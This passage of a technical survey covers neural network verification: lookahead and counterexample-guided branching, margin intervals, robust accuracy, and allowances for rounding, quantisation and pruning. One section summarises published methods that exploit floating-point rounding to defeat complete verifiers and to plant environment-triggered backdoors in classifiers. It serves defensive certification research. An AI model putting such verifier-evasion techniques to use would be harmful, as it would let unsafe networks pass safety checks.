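Davis and colleagues treat FSB as the simplest case of lookahead, a more general method that simulates splits before choosing one. FSB simulates one split per candidate, and their version simulates a second after it, because splitting a unit that looks unpromising at first may make the next split much more effective. The extra simulation is slow, so they use it only for the first five levels or rounds of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm, and then return to the normal rule.

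They tested it in two verifiers that score a simulated split differently. In Marabou, which draws on techniques from logic solvers, the score depends on how many other units the split makes stable. If it fixes a units in one half and b in the other, the score is

a · b / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine units in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a verifier has to finish both halves. In α-β-CROWN, which combines the two CROWN variants with branch and bound, the score depends on how much the bounds tighten.

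| Verifier and benchmark | Problems | Solved, usual rule | Solved, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, computer systems | 120 | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 298 | 295 |
| α-β-CROWN, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 112 |
| α-β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 200 | 129 | 130 |

The first row shows the largest gain, 57%. The usual rule there is BaBSR, an older scoring method, while the other two Marabou rows use Marabou's own rule. In α-β-CROWN, lookahead solved hardly any new problems, but it cut the average time on problems that needed branching by 15–24%.

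Lookahead mainly helps on hard problems. On one easy instance it increased Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, mostly because of the simulations. On a hard one it reduced the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including only 7 seconds of simulation. A margin search usually has to go deeper than a verdict search on the same network, so good early splits can save more time, but Davis and colleagues measured only verdicts.

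The simulations can also show that a unit never needs splitting. If its input is positive in both halves of a simulated split, the unit is always on. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, build on this by deriving such facts throughout the search. They report proving up to 34% more problems free of counterexamples. A margin search could reuse any fact that holds for every input in a part, but not one that holds only for inputs that violate the requirement.

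### Splitting where the relaxation went wrong

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) presents DRG-BaB, a method that takes the input that minimises the linear lower bound and checks how far each unit's relaxed output is from its real output there. It then splits a unit whose error contributes to the apparent violation.

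Two units with the same weight in the output illustrate the difference. The first unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and the second's from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split the first. At the point of apparent failure, the first unit's input is 8 and its triangle allows an output of up to 9, an error of 1. The second unit's input is 0 and its triangle allows an output of up to 2, an error of 2. Splitting the second unit therefore removes twice as much error at that point.

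Finding the point takes almost no extra time. A linear function over a box is lowest at a corner, so DRG-BaB sets each input to its lower bound if its coefficient is positive or zero, and to its upper bound if the coefficient is negative. An exact linear program would give a better point but runs slowly alongside a GPU. An ordinary attack would not work, because when it fails, it returns a point that does not violate the property even in the relaxation.

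However, the corner can be misleading. For the four-unit network, CROWN's line is lowest at x = 1, where the top edge of the third unit's triangle meets the ReLU and adds no error. The linear program's worst point is x = 0.5, where the third unit causes all the error. Only x = 0.5 leads to the best split. This may matter less with thousands of inputs, and the paper reports smaller searches and shorter times than with established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

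DRG-BaB is a verdict search and drops a part once its lower bound shows it is safe. Before splitting a part, it also runs the real network at the corner to check whether the violation is genuine. In a margin search, that run would provide an upper bound with no extra computation, even when the violation is not genuine.

### Skipping along a path

With all these rules, the verifier still computes a lower bound after every split. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* proposes BMiner, which skips many of these computations. Each step down a path in the search tree fixes one more unit, and the lower bound usually rises. At some depth it therefore turns positive, and the final proof does not need the bounds computed before that point.

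The first version of BMiner tries depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the bound is positive, and then repeatedly halves the remaining range. If the bound first becomes positive at depth 11, BMiner tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, followed by 12, 10 and 11, so it computes eight bounds instead of eleven. The second version extrapolates. If the bound is −6 at the start and −4 after four splits, it is rising by 0.5 per split, so BMiner jumps to depth 12 and corrects its estimate from there. In both versions, the verifier still has to check the branches it left along the way, one for each split on the path.

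The method depends on the bound rising steadily, which α-β-CROWN does not guarantee because it tunes its slopes again after each split and may end up with a worse bound. On the five networks in the study, the bound fell in only 0.1% to 3.4% of splits. When it does fall, a margin search can keep the bound from before the split, which still holds on each of the smaller parts.

In tests on 500 problems, the first version saved about 4% of α-β-CROWN's time on most networks. The second saved 17% to 29% on average and up to 44.7%, but in the worst case it took 16.7% longer because its jumps overshot. Another possible weakness is that BMiner picks the units for a long jump all at once, without updating their scores after each split.

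BMiner looks for the depth at which the bound passes zero. To compute a margin, it would have to look for the depth at which the bound passes the incumbent instead. This should suit the method well, because it can skip more bounds on longer paths. If the incumbent later falls, so does the target, and the parts the verifier has already discarded stay discarded.

### Closing the gap with staircases

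A method can also make the bounds converge without choosing which unit to split. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no on and off states. Their method is for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for good settings of many yes-or-no variables.

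They cut the input range of each unit into segments of width at most Δ. One staircase function takes the activation function's lowest value on each segment, and another takes its highest. Passing both staircases through the layers gives a number below f(x) and a number above f(x) for each input x. The minimum of the lower number over C is a lower bound on f*, and the minimum of the upper number over C is an upper bound.

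The paper proves that each of these minima is within K·Δ of f*, where the constant K depends on the network. The interval is therefore at most 2KΔ wide, and halving the segments halves this limit. The paper guarantees a verdict when Δ is below |f*|/(2K), but Δ below |f*|/K is enough, because both bounds then have the same sign as f*.

K grows with the size of the weights and multiplies from layer to layer, so the guarantee can require very narrow segments. For K = 50 and a margin of 0.2, the paper's condition requires segments narrower than 0.002. A unit whose input varies over a range of 4 would need more than 2,000 segments.

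In practice, far fewer segments were enough. The test covered 100 MNIST images on a sigmoid network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, at radii from 0.02 to 0.18. As the number of segments per unit increased from 2 to 64, the share of images with a definite verdict rose towards 100% at every radius. A binary code keeps the problem manageable, since six yes-or-no variables can label 64 segments. The whole problem took 288 variables instead of 3,072. But the results do not include the widths of the intervals, so it is less clear how quickly the margin itself becomes precise.

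The guarantee also assumes that the solver finds the true minimum of each staircase problem, but Ising machines search heuristically and may miss it. The upper bound remains valid after a miss, as long as the verifier runs the real network at the input the machine returns. For the lower bound, however, a miss gives a value that is too high, possibly higher than f*. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees apply to the mathematical formulation and that a heuristic solver may fall short of them. A certified margin therefore needs an exact solver for the lower bound, even if an Ising machine supplies the upper one.

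## What an interval tells that a verdict does not

Narrowing the gap to ε also determines the verdict on most problems. The sign of f* can remain unknown only if the true margin is no larger than ε.

### When a small gap settles the sign

Suppose the search has stopped with u − l ≤ ε. If f* is above ε, the lower bound must be positive:

l ≥ u − ε ≥ f* − ε > 0.

The first step uses the size of the gap and the second uses the fact that u is never below f*. The verdict is therefore safe. If f* is below −ε, the same reasoning from the other side gives

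u ≤ l + ε ≤ f* + ε < 0,

and the verdict is unsafe. Any problem that is still undecided must have a margin between −ε and ε.

The original four-unit network has f* = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the search can't stop until l is at least 0.1, so it always proves the network safe. With ε = 0.25, it may stop at l = −0.05 and u = 0.2, which doesn't determine the sign of f*, or at l = 0.05 and u = 0.3, which proves the network safe.

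An undecided result is still useful if it includes the gap. If the gap is 0.01, the result proves that no input in C violates the requirement by more than 0.01 and that at least one input comes within 0.01 of a violation, neither of which follows from "unknown" alone.

Only one of the two bounds has to be accurate enough to give a verdict. Proving a network safe requires a lower bound whose error, f* − l, is smaller than f*. Proving it unsafe requires an upper bound whose error is no larger than |f*|. In both cases, the bound determines the sign of f* if its relative error, the error divided by |f*|, is below 1.

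Li and colleagues measured α-CROWN's average relative error on MNIST. At δ = 0.01 it was 0.07, so on a typical safe image the bound would prove safety with plenty of room. At δ = 0.1 it was 5.02, so the error would have to shrink to a fifth of its size before the bound proved such an image safe.

### What each end of the interval proves

| Interval for f* | Verdict | What else the bounds prove |
|---|---|---|
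| 0.15 to 0.2 | safe | every input has at least 0.15 to spare, and some input has no more than 0.2 |
| −0.12 to −0.1 | unsafe | the worst violation is between 0.1 and 0.12 deep |
| −0.05 to 0.2 | unknown | no violation is deeper than 0.05 |
| −30 to 7 | unknown | no violation is deeper than 30 |

The last two rows get the same verdict, but an engineer would treat them very differently. In the third row, the verifier has already proved a slightly weaker requirement, and a little more branching may settle the original one. The fourth row gives almost no information about the network.

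*Cascading Robustness Verification* checks an image of an 8 with two semidefinite relaxations, one tighter than the other. In the sign convention used here, the looser relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.036 and rules out every rival digit except 2. The tighter relaxation raises the bound to 0.179, which proves the image robust. The paper labels the looser result "non-robust", the same label an image with a bound of −30 would get.

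An interval also gives verdicts for other thresholds. If the requirement changes from f > 0 to f > t, the network is safe for every t below l and unsafe for every t at or above u, so only thresholds from l up to u stay undecided. Suppose the predicted flow on a transmission line stays below its limit by a worst-case margin between 2.8 and 3 megawatts. The requirement still holds if the operator lowers the limit by 2 megawatts, but it fails if the operator lowers the limit by 4, with the input that gave the upper bound as a counterexample. Neither result requires another run of the verifier, though a reduction of 2.9 megawatts would. With only a "safe" verdict at the original limit, all three reductions would require one.

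The lower end of the interval is the safety margin that can be claimed, because it holds for every input in C. The upper end comes from a single input, and another input may be worse. When the network is unsafe, the lower end is also the figure to plan for, since it limits how large any violation can be. The upper end then gives the size of the violation that the verifier has demonstrated.

The midpoint of the interval, (l + u)/2, is the single estimate of f* with the smallest worst-case error. That error is half the gap, so it is at most ε/2 after a search with tolerance ε. The midpoint is not a guarantee, however, because it can overstate the margin. For the interval from 0.05 to 0.2, the midpoint is 0.125, which is 0.075 too high if f* is 0.05. For the interval from −0.05 to 0.2, the midpoint is 0.075, which is positive even though the network may be unsafe.

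The midpoint is also a poor estimate when one bound is much closer to the true value than the other. On the MNIST images at δ = 0.1, where the error in α-CROWN's lower bound made up almost the whole gap, the midpoint would have been about 17.6 too low on average. The upper bound would have been a far better estimate, although it could not support a claim of safety.

### Absolute and relative gaps

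A gap of 0.1 can be tiny or enormous, depending on the margin:

| f* | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap of 0.1 as a share of f* | 5% | 50% | 500% | 5,000% |

A relative tolerance avoids this problem by stopping the search when the gap is a small enough share of the margin. Since f* is unknown, the verifier can divide by |u| instead. If u is positive and (u − l)/u is at most 10%, then l is at least 90% of u and therefore at least 90% of the true margin. This rule doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. It also determines the sign of the margin, because u − l can be smaller than u only if l is positive.

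A relative tolerance is hard to meet when the margin is near zero. For a margin of 0.001, a relative gap of 10% requires bounds about 0.0001 apart, which may take an enormous search. If f* is zero, l can't be positive, so the relative gap stays at 100% or more while u is above zero. With an absolute tolerance, the search stops at the same width whatever the margin and leaves such cases undecided. A sensible rule is to use both, for example stopping at a relative gap of 10% or an absolute gap of 0.001, whichever comes first.

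Relative figures can also mislead when averaged. A few images with margins near zero can produce an average relative error as large as the 5.781 reported for gradient descent in E-Globe's CIFAR-10 test at δ = 0.03. Suppose an attack is off by 0.2 on each of ten images, nine with |f*| = 1 and one with |f*| = 0.004. The relative error is 0.2 on the nine images and 50 on the tenth, so the average is 5.18. The median, 0.2, describes the attack much better.

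The figure of 5.781 also helps determine whether Li and colleagues averaged gradient descent's errors in that test only over the images where it found a counterexample. A counterexample has a negative u, which lies between f* and zero, so its relative error is always below 1. An average above 5 is therefore impossible for those images alone, unless some f* values came from mixed-integer runs that stopped early. The average almost certainly includes images where gradient descent found no counterexample, at least at δ = 0.03.

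### Why small margins are hard to verify

Adding a constant to f moves the margin without changing anything else about the network. The same units stay unstable, and the relaxation makes the same errors. The four-unit network shows how much this affects the work:

| Constant added | f* | α-CROWN's lower bound | Attack from the left ends at | Attack from the right ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
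| 0 | 0.2 | −0.425 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.725 | 0.15 | −0.1 |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.025 | −0.15 | −0.4 |

With a margin of 0.7, the first lower bound proves safety without a split. With a margin of −0.4, gradient descent finds a counterexample whichever side it starts from. The two cases in between are harder because the safe one needs a split, and in the unsafe one the attack succeeds only if it starts on the correct side.

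Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, ran this experiment on trained networks. They compressed MNIST digits to a few numbers with principal component analysis and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The requirement was that the score for the odd class never exceed the score for the even class by more than a set amount. Changing that amount shifts f by a constant, so they could choose by how much the requirement held or failed. They called the resulting set of 27 problems PCAMNIST. Its base network has ten inputs and four layers of 25 units, and they tried it with twelve margins between −10,000 and 10,000, the closest to zero being 1 and −1.

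Each solver had two hours per problem on one processor core. Problems with large margins of either sign were easy, and those with small margins were "significantly harder". The paper plots the runtimes by margin but does not list them. No solver finished more than half of the 27 problems. The curves for different solvers had similar shapes, so Bunel and colleagues suggested that hard problems are hard in themselves and not just for a particular solver. The similarity could also come from a weakness the solvers shared, since they all relaxed each ReLU separately.

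The evidence on margins is limited because it comes from twelve settings of one network. Bunel and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with more solvers and saw the same pattern, but they warned against generalising from so few networks. Their mixed-integer solver also behaved inconsistently as the margin changed.

The 2020 paper added TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial networks whose margin is known exactly. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller random network. Its last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a constant m, so the output and the margin are m for every input. The tests used m = 1, 10 and 100. Running the network once gives an exact upper bound. Only the lower bound is difficult, because a relaxation tends not to preserve the equality between the copies. If interval arithmetic bounds each copy's output between −3 and 4, it bounds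 their difference between −7 and 7. The lower bound is then m − 7, which immediately proves safety for m = 100 and m = 10 but not for m = 1.

The results do not test this prediction, because Bunel and colleagues report only how many of the 81 problems each solver finished over time, without separating the problems by margin. Mixed-integer programming did best, and the methods that split the inputs did worst. Reluplex, one of the older solvers, wrongly reported counterexamples on several networks, although none can exist when the output is always positive. The paper acknowledges that random weights may not represent real networks. But the design is well suited to checking a tool that reports margins, since any interval that does not contain m is wrong.

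Varying the radius δ does not isolate the effect of the margin. In the same paper, properties of two convolutional MNIST networks became harder or easier depending on δ. A larger δ can lower the margin, but it also makes more units unstable, and either change can slow the search.

All of these solvers date from 2020 or earlier, and newer bounds are tighter, so fewer margins should now count as small. Margins near zero are still hard to verify, because when a safe image's margin is smaller than the error of its lower bound, proving it safe requires branching or a better relaxation. α-CROWN's error grew 76-fold on the MNIST images, which suggests that the range of hard margins widens quickly with the radius, at least on that network.

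Problems with small margins can still be quick to solve. The collision-detection problems that Ehlers created by bisection include some that lie extremely close to the boundary, yet most solvers in the 2017 tests handled them all in about ten seconds. The network is shallow and has few units, so even a thorough search is short.

However, some solvers gave wrong answers on those problems. Several mixed-integer versions looked for any point with an output of zero or less and stopped as soon as they found a value of zero. Because of rounding, some of those points were not real counterexamples. The version that minimised the output and stopped only at a negative value got every problem right. Searching for the minimum can therefore help near the boundary, even when the user only wants a verdict.

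### What a timeout suggests about the margin

If small margins take longer to verify, a timeout is weak evidence of a small margin, but it may also result from a large network, a loose relaxation or a poorly suited solver. On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the 2017 paper, Reluplex solved 79% of the 188 properties within two hours each. The best branch-and-bound method left only three unsolved after one hour. It therefore solved at least 36 of the 39 that Reluplex left open, so most of Reluplex's timeouts were evidently due to its method.

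A timeout is not good evidence that the network is safe, either. Deep violations are usually easier to find than shallow ones, so a long search that finds nothing makes a deep violation less likely. But in the GAMS test, a local solver returned 5.49 and missed a violation of at least 1.96.

When a verifier times out, its bounds on the margin are much more informative than the verdict alone. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 proves that the margin is small. If the interval is instead −30 to 7, the margin could still be large or small, and the wide gap suggests that a tighter relaxation would help more than another hour of the same search. The verifier usually has both bounds in memory, so it could report them without extra computation.

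### Robust accuracy is an interval too

Researchers usually summarise results on a dataset by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within δ. Each input contributes only a verdict of pass or fail, regardless of the size of its margin.

The true share of robust inputs is rarely known, because some inputs stay undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* bounds it from both sides. The share of inputs that a verifier certifies is a lower bound, since each has a proof of robustness. The share on which an attack fails is an upper bound, since every successful attack shows that an input is not robust. The gap between the bounds is the share of undecided inputs.

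In the paper's main MNIST example, the attack shows that at most 48% of the images are robust. A fast linear method certifies 14% of the images, and a slower semidefinite method certifies 22%. Using the slow method only where the fast one fails certifies 36% and cuts the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 36% and 48%. The network is the same throughout, so comparing it with another network on certified accuracy alone could lead to opposite conclusions depending on the verifier.

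(The figures 14, 22 and 36 add up exactly, which implies that the two methods had no certified image in common. That is odd for a loose and a tight relaxation of the same problem. The paper says that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, which may explain it.)

An interval for each input gives a more detailed picture. For any threshold t, the share of inputs with l > t can't exceed the share with f* > t, which can't exceed the share with u > t. Setting t = 0 gives the certified and attacked accuracy. Take five correctly classified images with these intervals:

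| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.8 |
| u | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.7 |

At t = 0, three images are certified and four survive the attack, so robust accuracy is either 60% or 80%. At t = 0.1, two images are certified and the same two survive the attack, so exactly 40% of the images have a margin of at least 0.1, even though robust accuracy is still uncertain. The undecided image matters little, because its margin is close to zero whether it is positive or negative.

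If every interval has a width of at most ε, the worst case for each undecided image lies within ε of the decision boundary, and the gap between certified and attacked accuracy can't exceed the share of images whose worst case is that close. Without the intervals, we can't tell whether a 12-point gap like the one on MNIST comes from images whose worst case is near the boundary or from loose bounds on images with large margins.

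### Robustness distributions

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue that robust accuracy leaves out too much. It requires choosing a radius in advance, and it doesn't show how much perturbation each input can take. Two networks may have similar robust accuracy even though a slightly larger radius would cause many inputs to fail in one but not in the other.

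They therefore estimate a critical radius for each input, the largest perturbation at which the label is provably still correct, and study how these radii are distributed over the dataset. They write the radius as "critical ε", but in the notation used here it is a value of δ. The radius is a distance in input space, not the safety margin, so it avoids the scale problem when comparing networks.

To find the critical radii, they run several verification queries at different values of δ in parallel. A safe result at one radius settles all smaller radii, and an unsafe result settles all larger ones, so the program can cancel those queries and start more useful ones. Because the radii come from a fixed grid, each critical radius is also an interval, between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest proved unsafe. This interval is at least one grid step wide, and timeouts and memory failures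 widen it.

For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, a statistical test supported the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. Such a test can only fail to find a departure from that shape, so this is not proof. But a log-normal curve makes it easy to see how robust accuracy can mislead. Suppose two networks both have a median critical radius of 0.02, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.3 for network A and 1 for network B. Their robust accuracy would be:

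| δ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Network B | 76% | 50% | 24% |

Networks A and B would score the same in a test at δ = 0.02, but A is much better against smaller perturbations and B is much better against larger ones. The better choice depends on the perturbations the network will face, so a single percentage gives no basis for choosing.

Bosman and colleagues also compared the same image across networks. An image that is easy to perturb on one network is generally easy to perturb on others, though the correlation is weaker on test images than on training images. The counterexamples differ between networks and often have different wrong labels. Robustness therefore depends on both the image and the network. Robust accuracy can't separate the two effects because it doesn't compare individual images.

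The distributions of critical radii for training and test images did not differ significantly on these networks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, significantly improved the distributions in most cases. It also generally made verification require more computation, and most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. On some networks for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, complete verification was too slow to give precise distributions. For now, the method is most useful on small networks, where there is enough time to run several queries for every image.

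### When a verdict is enough

If the requirement is fixed and has a simple yes-or-no consequence, a verdict may be enough. Even E-Globe stops by default once it has determined the sign of the margin.

A verdict search saves time by stopping early. In the earlier example with a steadily rising bound, a margin search ended with 16 times as many parts as a verdict search. At that ratio, the time needed to find the margins of 100 images would be enough to reach verdicts on 1,600. For a classifier whose scores have no natural scale, checking the larger sample is probably the better use of the time.

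The cascade of verifiers also saves time by stopping early, since it never runs the slow method on an image that the fast one has certified. To find margins, it would have to run the slow method on many of those images too, because a barely positive bound from the fast method does not determine how large the margin is.

Competition rules also reward verdicts. VNN-COMP 2026 gives no points for an "unknown" result, so a tool that encloses f* between −0.001 and 0.001 scores the same on that problem as one that returns nothing. A tool that proves a margin of 3 scores no higher than one that proves a margin of 0.01. Developers who want to win have little reason to keep tightening a bound after it passes zero, so a high rank is not evidence that a tool computes margins well.

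A user who knows how much margin is necessary can also build it into the requirement. If the transmission line needs 2 megawatts in reserve, the verifier can check whether the predicted flow always stays at least 2 megawatts below the limit. A safe verdict then guarantees the reserve, and the verifier doesn't have to compute how far the true margin exceeds 2 megawatts.

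## Using the margin as an allowance for rounding error and model changes

A verifier analyses a mathematical function, but the network that runs on a phone or in a car computes a slightly different one. Its arithmetic rounds almost every result, and engineers often compress or retrain a network after verifying it. The safety margin is how far f can drop before the requirement might be violated, so it can serve as an allowance for these differences.

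### The rule

Let f be the verified function and g the deployed one, and suppose they differ by at most η at every input in C. Since f never falls below l,

g(x) ≥ f(x) − η ≥ l − η.

The deployed network's worst-case value is therefore at least l − η, so the network is safe if l is greater than η. The upper bound needs no allowance, because running the deployed network on the incumbent's input gives a valid upper bound.

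Suppose an engineer stores the four-unit network's weights with fewer digits, which changes the third unit's weight from −2.5 to −2.6. This lowers f by 0.1 · ReLU(x), which is at most 0.1 on C, so η = 0.1. Both runs returned "safe" for the original network, but the verdict search stopped at a lower bound of 0.05. Subtracting η from that bound leaves −0.05, which does not prove the compressed copy safe. Subtracting it from the converged bound of 0.2 leaves 0.1, which does. This is a practical reason to keep tightening a lower bound after it has passed zero.

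The copy's true margin is 0.15, because the change lowers f by only 0.05 at x = 0.5. But no guarantee based on η alone can be better than l − η. For example, lowering the constant in f by 0.3 gives η = 0.3, and the resulting network's margin is exactly −0.1, the value given by the rule.

A search with tolerance ε may stop with a lower bound l as low as f* − ε, so it is certain to cover the deployed network only if f* exceeds η + ε. If the user knows η in advance, a verdict search on the requirement f > η is enough. Often, though, the copies of the network are made later. A proved margin of 0.2 then covers every copy with η below 0.2 without another run.

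For a classifier, η is twice the largest change in any class score, because the true class's score may fall while the rival's rises.

### Attacks that use rounding

Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. A single operation can be wrong by about 6 parts in 100 million. These errors can add up over the millions of operations a network performs, and the result also depends on the order of the additions. In float32, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 equals 0, because neighbouring numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 equals 1.

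*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses rounding error to defeat MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, which put f* barely above zero. They then took a nearly worst-case input from the verifier and made tiny random changes to its pixels, within the allowed radius, until the network as actually run misclassified it.

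They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same networks, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. The verifier had certified all of these images as robust.

CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness happened to act as an allowance for rounding error. Jia and Rinard could still fool it by designing the network themselves. In exact arithmetic, their network gave the rival class a score of 0 and the true class 10^−7, a lead small enough for rounding to overturn. They also point out that multiplying the scores by 10^7 makes such a network look normal. This raises the margin to 1, but the rounding error grows by the same factor, so the margin is no safer.

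*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) likewise exploits rounding to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. These networks contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later work by Szász and colleagues, whose backdoors respond to the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the number format. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) summarises their 2025 argument that a verifier that is sound for the real-valued model may not be sound for the deployed floating-point network. An η that is large enough on one machine may therefore be too small on another, even with identical weights.

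### A certificate that pays for rounding

Murray's method subtracts a proved allowance for rounding error from a Lipschitz bound. In exact arithmetic, if f has Lipschitz constant L and C is a Euclidean ball of radius δ around x0, then f is at least f(x0) − Lδ throughout C.

This step fails in floating point because the rounded output changes in jumps. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth and saw the outputs fluctuate irregularly, although no ReLU unit had switched. Murray therefore moves from the rounded network to the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound there, and moves back. Write f̂ for the rounded value of f. For any input x in C:

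1. f̂(x) is at least f(x) − E_ball, where E_ball bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball.
2. f(x) is at least f(x0) − Lδ.
3. f(x0) is at least f̂(x0) − E_ctr, where E_ctr bounds the rounding error at the centre.

Together these steps give the certification condition, which must hold against every rival class:

f̂(x0) − Lδ − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0.

E_ball is the η in the general rule. The centre error is included because the certifier gets the nominal margin from a rounded run. For the four-unit network at δ = 0.5, the exact bound is 0.95 − 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.2. Subtracting both errors would leave 0.1 if each could reach 0.05, and zero if each could reach 0.1.

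The certifier bounds the errors layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by up to roughly its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The layer then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the values it handles. The certifier must also check that no input in the ball can produce a value too large for the number format.

A developer can reduce the allowance before deployment by also running the network at x0 in float64, a format with 53 binary digits of precision. The difference between the two runs replaces most of the worst-case estimate of E_ctr, and the measured sizes of the values tighten E_ball. The table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies.

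| Network | Exact arithmetic | float32 | float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses by far the most. Its average rounding allowance was 109% of the average Lδ, so rounding used up more of the margin than the perturbation did. The figure was 17% for a network trained on particle-physics data and 8% for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 one. The difference comes from the inputs, because rounding error grows with the length of the input vector while Lδ grows with the radius. The ratio of length to radius was 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. On the particle-physics task, widening the hidden layers from 128 to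 1,024 units also increased the loss, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

The number format makes an even larger difference. In float64, the certificate covered the same images as in exact arithmetic on every network, but in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, it covered none. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, each with a relative error of up to 1/2,048, so the accumulated error bound can exceed the sum of the products' absolute values. The real errors may be much smaller than this bound, so the lack of certified images does not show that float16 networks are unsafe.

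Even at float64, however, Murray found inputs that refuted certificates issued for exact arithmetic by a certifier whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. On the ordinary float32 networks, the radii of the refuted certificates were far too small to matter in practice. Murray then altered the networks by setting the biases in the last hidden layer to a million or more and cancelling them in the output layer. Biases do not affect a Lipschitz constant, but float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so much of the signal was lost to rounding. The exact-arithmetic certificates now failed at the standard radii on 24 MNIST, 204 Fashion MNIST and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The new method certified nothing on these altered networks.

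A verifier with tighter bounds in exact arithmetic may do worse once it accounts for rounding. DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN, verified 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images in exact arithmetic, more than the Lipschitz method's 35.95%. With an allowance for float32 rounding, DeepPoly fell to 3.00%, while the Lipschitz method still verified 27.52%. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network. The comparison somewhat favours DeepPoly, since its perturbation sets were smaller and Murray's test gave it too small an allowance for rounding.

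### Quantised, pruned and fine-tuned copies

Quantisation usually changes a network much more than float32 rounding does. It stores weights and intermediate values as integers with few digits, so each value moves to the nearest available level, and values outside the range move to the nearest end of it. As with network twins, a useful bound on the change in f requires tracking the original network and its quantised copy together.

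Zonotopes can bound the difference between two networks' outputs. A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1, so whatever the networks have in common cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes with extra linear constraints to bound quantisation error over a whole input region, treating rounding and clamping to the range as a single step.

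In tests on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's error bounds at the two smallest radii were about 70–85% narrower on average than those of QEBVerif, an earlier tool, and took 65–80% less time to compute. The improvement varied with the number of bits, and QEBVerif gave tighter bounds at larger radii. An improvement of this size can determine whether a margin is large enough. If an older method bounds the change in f between −0.5 and 0.5, a margin of 0.2 is too small to cover it. Narrowing that interval by 80% gives −0.1 to 0.1, which the same margin covers.

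Only the downward change matters for safety. An interval from −0.1 to 0.4 is wide, but it still requires an allowance of just 0.1.

Pruning, which removes units or weights, can make η very large. Removing the fourth unit of the example network lowers f by up to 1.5, at x = 1. The rule then gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, while the pruned network's true worst case is −0.55. The bound is loose because the rule combines the lowest value of f, at x = 0.5, with the largest change, at x = 1. When η is this large, it makes more sense to verify the pruned network directly.

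Fine-tuning has no rounding step to limit how far each weight moves, but the developer has both sets of weights and can compare them. Murray's layer-by-layer argument adapts easily. If the two networks' values differ by at most D before a layer, then after it they differ by at most

‖W′‖ · D + ‖W′ − W‖ · r + ‖b′ − b‖.

Here W and b are the layer's old weights and biases, W′ and b′ are the new ones, and r is the greatest length its input vector can have in the original network. The matrix norms are spectral norms. Even if fine-tuning changed only the first layer, a difference of 0.01 in that layer's output could grow to 1.28 after seven more layers whose weight matrices each have a spectral norm of 2. The real difference may be far smaller, but the rule requires a proved bound.

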